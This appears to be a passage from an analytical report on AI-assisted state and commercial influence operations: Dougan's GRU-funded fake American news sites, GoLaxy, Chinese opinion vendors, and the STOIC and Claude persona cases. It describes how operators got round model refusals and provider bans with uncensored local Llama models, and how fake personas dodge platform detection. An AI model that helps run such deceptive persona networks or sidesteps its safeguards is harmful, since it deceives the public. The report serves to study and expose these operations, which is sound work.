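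The receipts show who sent the money. The claim that it came from the GRU relies on statements by intelligence services and governments, because nothing in the hacked files proves that Khoroshenky belongs to Unit 29155, as Faktenfackel notes. The US Treasury stated in December 2024 that the GRU had paid for the Center's AI server and websites. Ukrainian intelligence says the GRU paid for the servers and AI tools, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Their accounts agree, but they have not published the underlying evidence.

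The orders to Dougan are easier to document. In May 2022 Khoroshenky asked him to share two items about American laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, and Lyndell reports that he complied at once. Unit 29155 had promoted the laboratory story since 2018. Korovin, who managed several foreign reporters in Moscow, passed on other tasks. Khoroshenky once demanded that the reporters report "within one hour" that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries, and promised everyone bonuses. When Dougan, a former Marine, offered to train Russian soldiers, Korovin told him he would do more for victory by promoting his laboratory story.

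Dougan depended on these men for money and for support with his application for Russian citizenship. They reminded him that he had few other options, since he was wanted in the United States. The application dragged on until the summer of 2023, and at one point he threatened to seek help from the Chinese embassy.

Dougan's account has changed. In 2024 he told the Post that he didn't know Korovin or Khoroshenky, that DC Weekly wasn't his and that "no one sends me money for anything". He suggested that the documents were fabrications. Korovin called the claims absurd, and Dugin denied any affiliation with the GRU. In 2026 Dougan told CORRECTIV that he works for the Center as an "adviser". He said he had received no money for running DC Weekly and had never accepted any from someone called Yuri, adding that he would gladly take the GRU's money if it offered. Faktenfackel notes that this denial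 is narrow. It doesn't rule out payments from the Center or explain the receipts.

### How the sites worked

The operation centred on a program that Dougan had written himself, and the hacked files include a simulation of it. The program filled more than 40 sites with thousands of articles. Most of the sites posed as American local media, but others were in French, Ukrainian and Swahili.

The program took articles from real outlets and passed them to a language model. At DC Weekly, a model first scored each story for importance. In one leaked note, a Fox News report on abuses at the American tax agency scored 75, and Wack and colleagues presume that the scores helped determine what the site published. A model then rewrote the article following stored instructions, which in the hacked files include writing as a "pro-Russian journalist". Recorded Future found that the operators asked for the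 result in JSON, a format with labelled fields that lets other software publish the text automatically. The article then appeared under an invented journalist's name on a site built from a commercial template.

Apparently nobody read the articles before they went online, so the model's remarks to its operator were often published too. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 articles from 84 French sites in the network and found such remarks on 50 of the sites. One article ended with a ten-point checklist on which the model had marked its own compliance. The instructions were to rewrite the text in French, remove references to other media, condemn President Macron, President Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, and write positively about Putin. The model was also told to dwell on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them. The original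 was about Jeffrey Epstein and did not mention them, but the model added a criticism of the economy. Another article in the collection blames Macron's government for ignoring the theft of expensive bicycles.

The checklist comes from a single article. Icard and colleagues found the remnants with another AI model, and they did not check its accuracy against human readers. But the rest of the collection fits the instructions. About 11% of the sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in similar articles from the Ouest-France press group, as one would expect if the model writing the articles had to strip out other media.

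Most of these articles promoted no particular story and made the site look like a working newspaper until the operators needed it for a fabrication. Of 35 American sites that Recorded Future studied in 2025, only six had published a fabrication or appeared in social media posts. People still did much of the work on the fabrications. In October 2023 DC Weekly falsely reported that Zelensky's wife had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York, citing a video interview with a former employee of the shop. The woman in the video was a student and beauty salon manager from St Petersburg. AI contributed more to later fakes, including a recording from August 2024 that used a clone of Barack Obama's voice to imply that Democrats had ordered the attempt on Donald Trump's life.

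Readers came mainly through social media. Meduza reports that one X account, Johnny Midnight, published almost 60 of the fabrications to more than 630,000 followers. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it and restored it a week later without explanation. Its owner is unknown.

### What AI changed at DC Weekly

DC Weekly is a rare propaganda site that outsiders can study both before and after it adopted AI. Wack and colleagues downloaded almost everything it had published before its exposure in December 2023, and analysed the 22,889 articles posted between April and November of that year, about 94 a day. (Their study has the same title, *Generative propaganda*, as the interview study by Daepp and colleagues in Taiwan and India.) Until 20 September the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American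 site. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. One of the first rewritten stories carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the site switched to AI. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect. A second analysis also found a jump in weekly output at the date of the switch. The researchers cannot rule out that something else, such as the budget, changed at the same time.

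The increase is a little surprising, because copying articles already took little effort. But Wack and colleagues suggest that AI also helped to choose the articles, and it could translate Russian ones and give neutral reports the slant the operators wanted. Before the switch, the operators had to find articles that already had that slant, which limited them to a few partisan sites. AI also hid the copying, since searching for a sentence no longer led to the original.

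The site's subjects changed as well. The researchers used a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" fitted each article. Between June and October the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas attacked Israel in October, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for articles about Israel and Ukraine. The site had also begun drawing on Fox News, which may account for some of the change. The researchers concede that the shift could have been an unintended result of adopting AI and not a strategy.

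They also conclude that the articles became more diverse, but this result is weaker than it looks. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how far each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of those shares, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of one topic. Entropy is zero when an article belongs wholly to one topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45, which they call almost twice as high, though the increase is about 55%. The average also measures the mixture of topics within a typical article, so a site could publish on many more subjects without changing it if each article kept to one.

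For the persuasion test, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They showed them to American adults recruited online, asked how far people agreed with the article's main claim and how credible the site seemed, and analyzed responses from 880 participants. Reading an article from either period substantially raised agreement compared with not reading it. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI versions, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

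AI therefore let one operator publish much more with no measurable loss of persuasiveness, even with 2023 models. But participants were paid to read the articles, while real readers have to find the site first. The study also did not test whether AI could invent a story like the Cartier one.

### A server in a Moscow apartment

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers handles every request, so it can refuse to write a text, close a customer's account and keep records for the police. The FBI used such records to trace some of Doppelganger's ChatGPT users. By the spring of 2024, Dougan's sites were having trouble getting access to Western AI systems. One of the sites, the Chicago Chronicle, was blocked, and another, DC Weekly, needed a new address. Dougan asked Korovin for money to build a server that would generate the content itself.

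The server went into operation that summer. ScienceBlog's *Moscow's AI Machine*, reporting the Treasury's sanctions on the Center, places the server in a Moscow apartment paid for by the GRU. According to Gnida Project, a group that tracks Storm-1516, the Treasury's notice describes GRU support for the Center and its "U.S.-based facilitators" to build the server and a network of 100 websites. Gnida takes the facilitators to be Dougan. If so, "U.S.-based" is an odd description, since he had lived in Russia for eight years.

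An open-weight model is a set of files. Once Dougan had copied them to his own machine, the maker could no longer see his requests and had no account to close. The maker's remaining defence was the model's training to refuse certain requests, which other people had already removed. Recorded Future names Dolphin and Lexi, two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3, as the models he likely used. Each has about eight billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At two bytes per parameter, each model takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one expensive gaming graphics card. The GRU's money was useful, but a determined hobbyist could have paid for the essential hardware.

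The evidence that Dougan hosted his own models is better than the evidence that they were Dolphin and Lexi. He told a Moscow round table in January 2025 that he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to retrain Western models, and he mentioned an uncensored Llama. During an interview with French television, his screen showed a script that started Ollama, a program for running models locally. Recorded Future then settled on Dolphin and Lexi largely because they were the most popular uncensored versions of Llama.

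Icard and colleagues tested this guess by having seven models rewrite the French articles and genuine press articles. They assumed that a language model changes machine-written text less than human-written text. As expected, Dolphin, Lexi and the ordinary Llama made fewer changes to the propaganda than to the press articles, but so did two Mistral models, one of them by the widest margin. The results support the view that a language model wrote the articles, but they don't show which one.

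Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future found articles that included the model's requests for clarification or messages that it could not visit websites. Dougan complained at the round table that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news".

It is also unclear how much the server increased his audience. Output grew quickly after it was installed, but monthly views rose only modestly. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, counted 37.7 million views for the network by May 2024 and 64 million by October. The Post described this as dramatic growth, but the figures are running totals since September 2023. They average about 4.7 million views a month up to May and 5.3 million afterwards, in the last months of an American presidential campaign.

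### The falling-out

By early 2026 Dougan was angry with Russia, which had taken him in. In March, when the communications regulator blocked Telegram and tightened restrictions on tools for getting around such blocks, he told friends that he was almost ready to call on citizens to rise up. Korovin warned him that it wasn't worth moving to Russia "just to end up in prison". Dougan also complained about his earnings and threatened to leave for Belarus. According to Lyndell, he kept offering his help to the security services, whose officers had lost patience with him.

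Sources disagree about when Dougan stopped running the sites. In September 2025, Recorded Future counted at least 200 new CopyCop sites that year, 141 of them posing as French media, in addition to 94 sites aimed at the German election. It judged that Dougan "very likely" operated them. Gnida Project found no clear evidence that he ran any sites after 2024, though it recognised his voice as the narrator of one later campaign.

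The hacked files support Recorded Future on part of this. The program's list includes sites in Swahili and Ukrainian, and Recorded Future had found the network's first sites in those languages in July 2025. Gnida wrote before the hack and could not have known about the list. But the list has no German sites. In November 2024 a contact saved as "Vlad FSB", whom The Insider identifies as an officer of Russia's domestic security service, wrote to Dougan that they could propose working on Germany, where it was possible to help "pro-Russian forces". CORRECTIV found no evidence in the files that Dougan did so, and he denies any part in the election campaign. The German government attributes that campaign to the Center. The EU sanctioned Dougan in December 2025.

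Since then, Storm-1516 has had less need for the kind of newspaper site Dougan specialised in, and it now often creates a website for a single story. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* describes three fake videos from June and July 2026 about a new data centre. One appeared on a copy of TechCrunch that the operators had registered three days earlier, and few people saw it. The third, which posed as an Iranian military threat, got more than 1.6 million views, 1.4 million of them from a single X post. Meduza reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the group produced fake stories at twice the previous year's rate.

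### What Russia acquired

Dougan was a man recruited for his useful skills more than the owner of a captured business. PBSOTalk was a personal campaign, and he left it behind in Florida. He told Korovin in 2023 that DC Weekly was getting hundreds of thousands of views a month, enough to sell some advertising, but none of the investigations reports any income from it. By this report's definition he was hired, because the Center or its deputy director paid him. He does not quite fit the definition of a commercial AI content operation, since his only known income from the sites came from the client. The exact date of his conversion is uncertain, but he was working with the Center by March 2021, and the first known payment came in April 2022.

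He could still argue that he would have done it all anyway. He made the laboratory video before the first known payment, and he told the Post that if the sites were his, he was "merely fighting fire with fire." That is plausible, and it probably explains why he was so cheap. The state paid for equipment and upkeep but didn't have to buy his opinions, and its hold over him came from his need for a passport. In return, he offered an American's sense of which stories would catch on at home. NewsGuard's researcher thought this made his work more effective than other Russian campaigns.

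Another part of Storm-1516 looks more like the takeover of an existing operation. Gnida Project's *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience* describes it as almost certainly an offshoot of Lakhta, the influence project of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind the Internet Research Agency (the "troll factory") and the Wagner mercenaries. Prigozhin died in August 2023, the month Storm-1516 appeared. The group is thought to include former troll factory staff and has close ties to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a pseudo-human-rights organisation he launched.

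On this reading, a private network that had served the state lost its owner, and its staff went on working under the GRU and the Presidential Administration. In leaked chats, Sofia Zakharova, the official who oversaw the Social Design Agency, also discussed reports on two Storm-1516 campaigns. The timing and the shared people make this reading likely, but no contract or order documents a handover. The state also doesn't seem to be the only one using what Prigozhin's people left. In 2026 the X accounts that spread Storm-1516's stories also promoted videos for "Stalin's Falcons", a recruitment brand linked to a Russian drone factory. The company behind the brand's website is an ordinary internet marketing firm. Gnida can't tell whether someone directs the accounts centrally or whether one of their operators also takes work from other clients.

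## Chinese companies that sell public-opinion services to the state

For about 15 years, Chinese government offices have paid companies to monitor online opinion and often to steer it. Some of these companies now also work on foreign platforms. Officials can buy these services on an ordinary market, whereas Russia got comparable services, in the form of fake American newspapers, by supporting a fugitive who knew how to build them.

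### Why officials buy opinion services

The Chinese Communist Party holds that it must steer public opinion, a principle it calls "public opinion guidance". *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund, explains how this principle created a market for public-opinion services. The party treats a wave of online anger, or "public opinion incident", as a failure of government, and such an incident can damage the careers of the officials responsible. In 2016 a central directive required government units at every level to respond to these incidents promptly. Propaganda departments, police bureaus, courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices began to buy monitoring services routinely.

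A typical monitoring product tracks what people post about the client across social media and sends a warning when criticism starts to spread. No company dominates the business. Agencies buy from many vendors, often local ones. State media groups such as People's Daily and Xinhua own a large share of the vendors, and others grew out of state research institutes.

When officials inside China get a warning, they can have the posts censored or send in commentators to change the subject. Vendors therefore also sell software for managing commentators. Administrators use Army Dog, a product of the Beijing company Zhongke Dianji, to assign tasks, hand out talking points, choose when and where comments appear, and check what each commentator has done. People still do most of the writing. The Communist Youth League alone has a network of 20 million part-time volunteers.

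Officials generally can't censor foreign platforms, so commenting is their main tool there. Ohlberg says they care about these platforms because Chinese people at home and abroad use them, so a scandal about a Chinese city can begin on X, and because Beijing sees them as a place to compete with the West. Even authorities in small cities with little international exposure now want their vendors to monitor Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts. The vendors had few staff who could write convincingly in foreign languages, and generative AI solves much of that problem.

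### GoLaxy's origins

GoLaxy, known in Chinese as Zhongke Tianji, grew out of a software laboratory founded in 1998 at the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. By 2009 its website was offering a Public Opinion Monitoring System to government and corporate clients. The advertising used the 2008 Sanlu scandal, in which contaminated milk powder poisoned babies, as an example of a crisis the system was meant for. Defense One (2025) dates the company's founding to 2010, so the laboratory's team was probably selling the product before the company formally existed.

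GoLaxy still has close ties to the state. Its chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also deputy director of the institute. Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer maker on the US export blacklist, is an investor, and The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) lists a Sugon vice president among GoLaxy's directors. The same profile gives a 2022 valuation of $44.2 million, which is modest for a company that reportedly employs nearly 1,000 people.

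GoLaxy describes itself as a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no government affiliation. Its chairman's other job refutes the claim of no affiliation, but doesn't show that officials direct the company's work. Defense One notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control, and American officials think that Beijing may not manage the company day to day, although the Party has ultimate control over it.

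### What the GoLaxy papers show

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he first read them by pasting chunks into a language model, then brought in Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin. Vanderbilt has since published them as *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the source appears to have been an employee angry about pay and working conditions. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

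The papers describe a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The company collects posts from Chinese and Western platforms and profiles the people who write them. The system is then supposed to detect a shift in opinion or an argument that Beijing dislikes, write a reply suited to the target, and publish it through invented personas that can keep up a conversation. The company says GoPro can already do this and has produced "certain political effects".

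The company says it ran campaigns before that. During China's COVID lockdowns, it used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's pandemic policy, apparently to little effect. It also identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and pushed messages playing down dissent, to counter opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 National Security Law. Both jobs probably predate capable text generators, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and China abandoned its zero-COVID policy a month later. AI may have helped sort the accounts, but the Times compares the Facebook work to a Russian troll farm's.

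GoLaxy's work on Taiwan looks more like consultancy. In December 2023, a month before the presidential election, it recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions among voters. The papers do not make clear whether GoPro wrote or distributed any of them. The material on the United States describes only information collection. GoLaxy claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and to track more than 2,000 public figures. Former US officials said they had seen no GoLaxy influence operation in the United States.

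Goldstein and Benson draw stronger conclusions from the papers. In the Times they called AI-driven propaganda "operational", and Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) describes sophisticated AI campaigns "apparently deployed" in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The papers are good evidence that GoLaxy ran campaigns with fake accounts, because a company has little reason to invent a failed campaign. They are much weaker evidence that AI ran any of them. The claims about GoPro's abilities read like sales material. Ohlberg writes that researchers who examined the fake accounts in the files found them at an early stage of development, and that the industry's fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing.

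GoLaxy's internal complaints about its difficulties abroad are more believable than its boasts, because it had no reason to exaggerate them. Western platforms look for groups of accounts that share an internet address or post when their supposed owners would be asleep. GoLaxy therefore gave each persona one device, one stable address and one time zone. This makes the accounts harder to catch but removes much of the saving from automation, since each identity must be maintained separately. The company still struggled to create personas on Facebook and complained of limited funds. It says it collects 1.8 million WeChat articles and four million X posts a day, but only 10,000 posts from Facebook.

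GoLaxy has since adopted models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and says they have improved its monitoring. The Record describes DeepSeek as the software that runs the personas. That may be GoLaxy's plan, but most of the dated papers are older than the models that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025.

### GoLaxy's clients and its denial

The papers list the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, among the clients, along with internal security agencies. Former US officials told the Times that American intelligence had confirmed these partnerships, but they released no evidence. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson, 2026) says only that the firm "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military. The Times describes no contract or invoice for any of the campaigns.

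GoLaxy denied having government ties, building a bot network, or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections. However, it had publicly listed security and military bodies among its customers, which contradicts its denial of government ties. After the Times contacted the company, it removed references to its national security work from its website, and Goldstein saw a whole section on government relationships disappear. The deletions don't prove anything about Hong Kong or Taiwan, because a company that feared American sanctions would remove its military clients from its website whether or not it had ever run a fake account.

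### Comments about data centres and tariffs

In June 2026 OpenAI reported on a company that fits Ohlberg's description of the market. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that OpenAI had banned. One group complained about data centres and the other about tariffs. Only the data centre group appears to have worked for a business. OpenAI believes its members were on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

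The team wrote its prompts in Chinese and used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. It took an article from a regional American newspaper about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. It then asked for comic strips and short comments blaming data centres for rising household electricity prices. Accounts posing as Americans posted the results on X with links to genuine news stories. One of the hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the posts criticised data centres.

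Much of the team's other work concerned Chinese people abroad. It asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, but ChatGPT refused. It also wrote to a YouTuber while posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States (students, mothers, clerks), and encouraged him to get a former Chinese police officer living in America to talk about the country's "dark side". ChatGPT supplied code for logging in to several platforms automatically and tidied lists of usernames for spreadsheets.

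The most revealing material is a set of work reports that the team asked ChatGPT to polish. One describes a plan for Facebook in which staff would create believable personas with daily lives, begin with lifestyle posts, have the accounts interact with one another, combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements, and keep backup accounts for when Facebook removed the originals. Ceselkoski taught much the same method in Veles ten years earlier as a way to earn advertising income.

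The users in the tariff group wrote like people connected with the police, though OpenAI could not establish where they worked. They asked for assessments of the risk from protests, school bullying and petitioners, and one called its accounts a "water army", Chinese slang for paid or organised commenters. They also asked for cartoons about American trade policy, specifying that these show President Trump but not Xi Jinping, and for comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

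Most of the posts in the two campaigns got little or no engagement, and OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the data centre posts beyond the operation's own accounts. It put the tariff campaign in the lowest of six categories on the scale it later used for the Russian and Iranian campaigns with invented journalists.

OpenAI needs data centres, so it would benefit from suspicion that Chinese agents are behind local opposition to them. Outsiders can't check its identification of the company, which it does not name. But OpenAI also says that the concerns about electricity prices are genuine and that the posts failed, which it would have been tempted to leave out if it had wanted to discredit the opposition.

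It is also unclear who ordered the data centre posts. OpenAI infers that the company worked for provincial governments, but reports no order or payment from any of them for this campaign, and a Chinese province has no obvious interest in the price of American electricity. The team may have had another client. It may also have been building up its accounts with topical material, as its Facebook plan recommended, or trying to show a customer what it could do.

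### Fake local newspapers

Chinese public relations firms offer a different service, placing articles on what look like foreign news sites. Mandiant, a cybersecurity company now owned by Google, exposed the first large network in 2022, linking 72 sites in 11 languages to Shanghai Haixun Technology, a marketing firm. Citizen Lab's *PAPERWALL* (2024) described another 123 sites that posed as local outlets in 30 countries, with names such as Eiffel Post and Sevilla Times.

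Most content on the Paperwall sites was harmless. Their operators copied articles from real local newspapers and added press releases, many of them about cryptocurrencies. They also published articles from Chinese state media and anonymous attacks on Beijing's critics. One attack, on the virologist Li-Meng Yan, appeared in English on every active site, regardless of which country the site claimed to be from. The operators often deleted such attacks later, which makes the campaign harder to trace. Citizen Lab suspected automation because of the volume of content but did not report any use of generative AI.

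Citizen Lab attributed the network to Shenzhen Haimai Yunxiang Media, or Haimai, on stronger evidence than South Korean intelligence had published. The Koreans had relied mainly on Haimai's advertisements for space on the sites, but at least three other firms were selling the same space. Citizen Lab found that the two oldest sites carried the same Google AdSense number as Haimai's own website. The number identifies the account that collects the advertising money, so it is strong technical evidence of who operated the sites, but it does not identify the customer who ordered the attack on Yan. China's embassy in Washington did not address ownership. It said that labeling pro-China content disinformation was "typical bias and double standard", as Newslaundry's *123 Chinese websites 'posing as local news outlets' in 30 countries* (2024) reports.

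In November 2024 Google grouped Haixun, Haimai and two other firms under the name GLASSBRIDGE. Haixun alone had more than 600 sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Deindexes Chinese Propaganda Network*. The Record reported that Google thought the firms were probably linked to the Chinese government because they published similar content, behaved alike and had connections with one another. Google also believed that they took instructions from a single customer, whom it could not identify.

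Later research makes it less likely that the network had a single customer. In *Baybridge*, a study for the French military's research institute IRSEM, Charon (2025) found that Haixun and Haimai sold 104 identical packages of foreign "media", which firms all over China resold. In such a market, identical articles would appear across the whole network even without coordination. Charon also found that most of the political material in the latest articles from 12 of Haimai's French sites favoured Russia, and a Chinese government department would have had little reason to order such material.

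Haimai sells openly to political customers. Charon found 13 packages labelled "Political Propaganda" on Haimai's price list, covering countries from Japan to Romania. Wu Yanni co-founded the company, and a Shenzhen researcher of the same name belongs to the city Party committee's propaganda team. Charon thinks they are the same person but can't entirely rule out a coincidence.

### What the clients were buying

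Citizen Lab found that even the better-visited of these sites had only about 50 visitors a day, so they would be a very poor purchase for a client trying to influence the French. They make more sense as a way to impress people in China. For example, in December 2022 an article on Chinese platforms announced that 26 British and French media had covered the Central District of the city of Jinan. Its screenshots showed sites from Haimai's British and French propaganda packages.

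Graphika's *Glass Onion* describes a network of fake outlets, with addresses such as ukguardiannet and losangelestimesnet, connected with 30 Chinese companies. The commerce bureau of Changchun, a city in north-east China, published its contract with Jilin Baitao, one of the agencies that used the network. For 109,500 yuan ($15,455), Baitao was to place more than 50 reports in international media, make short videos, and fill a column with over 350 articles about the city's exhibitions. That is less than $40 per report or article, even if none of the money went to the videos. The contract listed the fake outlets by name. One article that probably resulted from it gave the wrong month for the trade fair it was promoting.

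Graphika could not tell whether the bureau knew that the outlets were fake. Either the city was the victim of a cheap fraud, or officials knew and were presumably deceiving their superiors. In both cases, the contract shows that a government paid an agency in this market to publicize a trade fair.

The same sites also carried articles attacking Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. X accounts that Graphika links to Spamouflage, a long-running network of pro-China fake accounts, spread links to the articles. Graphika had traced many of the advertisements to a company, but it could not do the same for these articles because the operators kept the pictures on a private server. Graphika suspects a covert client aligned with the government but has found no contract or payment.

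Exposure has not put the firms out of business. Radio Free Asia's *Examining fake news sites generating Chinese propaganda* noted that some of the Paperwall sites had gone blank by April 2024. Haimai's owners had registered a second company in March, seven weeks after Citizen Lab's report. Google removed more than 1,000 of the networks' sites from Google News and its Discover feed, according to Taiwan News, but Charon found Haimai's packages still on sale in 2025 and several of the sites still publishing. The removal matters little because the sites had no readers and clients can still take screenshots of the articles. Since April 2024, Haixun has also sold a service that uses language models to translate articles and help write them.

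### Whether the state converted these companies

Public records and leaks show different customers. Chinese cities and hospitals publish their tenders, while military and intelligence units usually don't, as Ohlberg points out. The public records therefore show mostly routine purchases, such as early warnings and trade-fair publicity. The GoLaxy papers show a more aggressive business, but they come from one company that was trying to impress its most powerful customers. The typical vendor is probably more like those in the tenders.

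A state institute created GoLaxy, and government clients were among its intended buyers by 2009, so the state did not convert an independent business. Press coverage quoted by Schneier in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* compares such firms with American surveillance and propaganda companies that also began as academic projects and grew by pursuing government contracts. GoLaxy moved from monitoring public opinion to secretly influencing it, and then from targeting Chinese citizens to targeting people in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Social Design Agency changed in much the same way when the Kremlin directed it at foreign readers.

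The word fits the public relations firms better, because they built their sites largely to sell advertising and press releases, and political customers could then use the same sites. Even for these firms, the change is hard to date. Haixun's owner was already advertising public relations for governments in 2013, eight years before he registered Haixun. "Hired" describes Baitao's work for Changchun and probably GoLaxy's for its security clients, though the evidence that GoLaxy was paid is much weaker. "Co-opted" would be misleading for most of these companies, since officials had no need to pressure suppliers who were already competing for their business.

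## Firms that sell influence to several clients

The Chinese vendors in the public tenders mostly work for the offices of one state. Other firms work for anyone who pays, and their clients may include both government ministries and online casinos. After identifying such a firm, investigators still have to find out who ordered each campaign, because the client may differ from one campaign to another.

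### A hundred personas run by Claude

In April 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that it had stopped a commercial service from using Claude to run fake personas on Facebook and X. The service had about 100 personas, which interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025). Anthropic judged that the service was run for money and had clients in several countries, and it found at least four separate campaigns.

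The campaigns had little in common. Some personas praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others talked to Europeans about energy security and to Iranians about cultural identity, backed Albanian political figures, or promoted development projects and politicians in Kenya. Most of the opinions were moderate. The operator wanted accounts that would last and did not try to make posts go viral, probably because viral posts attract moderators.

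Troll farms pay people to write comments and to choose which posts to comment on. This operator used Claude for both. The operator's software kept a structured record of each persona's character, themes and past conversations. When a real user posted something, Claude used the record to decide whether that persona would comment, like or share, and wrote any comment in the persona's voice and language. Candid.Technology adds that the operator had instructed the personas to answer with humour or sarcasm when somebody called them bots. All four campaigns ran on the same framework, so adding a client presumably required little more than new personas and themes. Unlike later groups that ran autonomous bots on open-weight models, the operator depended on a company that could close its account.

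Anthropic thought the campaigns were consistent with state-sponsored work but found no affiliation with any state. State sponsorship is plausible because comments about Emirati business conditions or European energy supplies earn no advertising money, and a government would want people to read them. But a chamber of commerce might also pay to have the Emirates praised, and a Kenyan politician might pay for his own promotion. Anthropic could see what the operator typed into Claude, but an operator has no particular reason to type the client's name.

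The mixture of subjects also makes it less likely that a single state was behind the campaigns, since no government has an obvious stake in Albanian politics, Kenyan development and Iranian identity all at once. If states were involved, there were probably several, each buying one campaign, and perhaps private clients as well.

Anthropic did not name the service, so outsiders can't check any of this. The case also doesn't show how common such services are. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its examples represent broader patterns, but also that it chose them because they clearly illustrate new trends. The tens of thousands of real accounts indicate how active the personas were, but nobody knows how many of the people behind those accounts noticed, let alone changed their minds.

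### STOIC and the Israeli ministry

Journalists named a state client of STOIC, a Tel Aviv firm. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* describes STOIC as a political marketing and business intelligence company. OpenAI and Meta exposed STOIC's fake accounts in May 2024.

OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) reports that STOIC used the company's models to write and edit material for X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and several websites. The material attacked Hamas and Qatar and supported Israel. Some promoted the Histadrut, Israel's main trade union federation, and some criticised the BJP, India's ruling party. OpenAI named the operation after Zeno, the founder of Stoic philosophy, and added "zero" because hardly anyone engaged with the posts.

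According to KQED, Meta found that the accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and addressed people in the United States, Canada and Israel. They praised the Israeli army, complained about antisemitism at universities and criticised the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Meta banned STOIC and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. STOIC used AI to write articles and comments and to make up names and biographies for the fake accounts, but OpenAI stressed that none of the operations it exposed that month, including STOIC's, relied on AI-generated material alone.

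Neither company named a client, but in June 2024 The New York Times reported, citing Israeli officials and documents, that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign about the war from STOIC and allocated about $2 million to it. The ministry denied involvement and any connection with STOIC. The officials may have had their own quarrels with the ministry, but documents and several people who agree are better evidence than a denial from the body with the most to lose.

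The ministry is much less likely to have ordered the rest of STOIC's output. Israel's government was on good terms with the BJP, so it had no evident reason to pay for attacks on the party during an Indian election. Someone else may have ordered them, or the firm may have been trying out a new market at its own expense. An analyst who traced the pro-Israel posts to the ministry and assumed it was behind everything from STOIC would probably have accused Israel of interfering in India.

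The exposure did not necessarily stop STOIC from working. OpenAI pointed out in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* that it had disrupted the activity, not the firm. A political marketing company that loses its ChatGPT accounts keeps its staff and customers.

### Articles for sale in London

The London Post looks like a dull local news site. Dinneen's investigation for the London business newspaper City AM, *The mysterious media moguls behind London's pink slime propaganda machine*, found stories about a new Tesco in Hounslow and a council planning decision, most of them copied almost word for word from press releases. About 23,000 articles carry the byline "Ldn-Post", including advertisements for unregulated casinos, an item called "Best Ukrainian Brides" and long attacks on businessmen from Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

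Journalists call such sites "pink slime", after a filler made from beef scraps. They rely on the trust people have in local newspapers. Operators buy the web addresses of newspapers that have closed, according to Christine Lepird, who studied such sites at Carnegie Mellon University (Kennedy, 2025, *Dubious UK local news websites, Russian links and cash for coverage*). The London Post's publisher, 2Trom Media Group, also acquired existing titles. A tweet from a defunct trade outlet put the price of one of them, Manchester TV, at $150,000 in 2018.

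AI seems to have contributed little here. Dinneen thought that some stories showed signs of AI but that people had worked on most of them. The filler is largely press releases, which are free to copy, so the London Post is only loosely a commercial AI content operation. But AI makes its business, publishing other people's articles under a neutral name for money, easier to copy.

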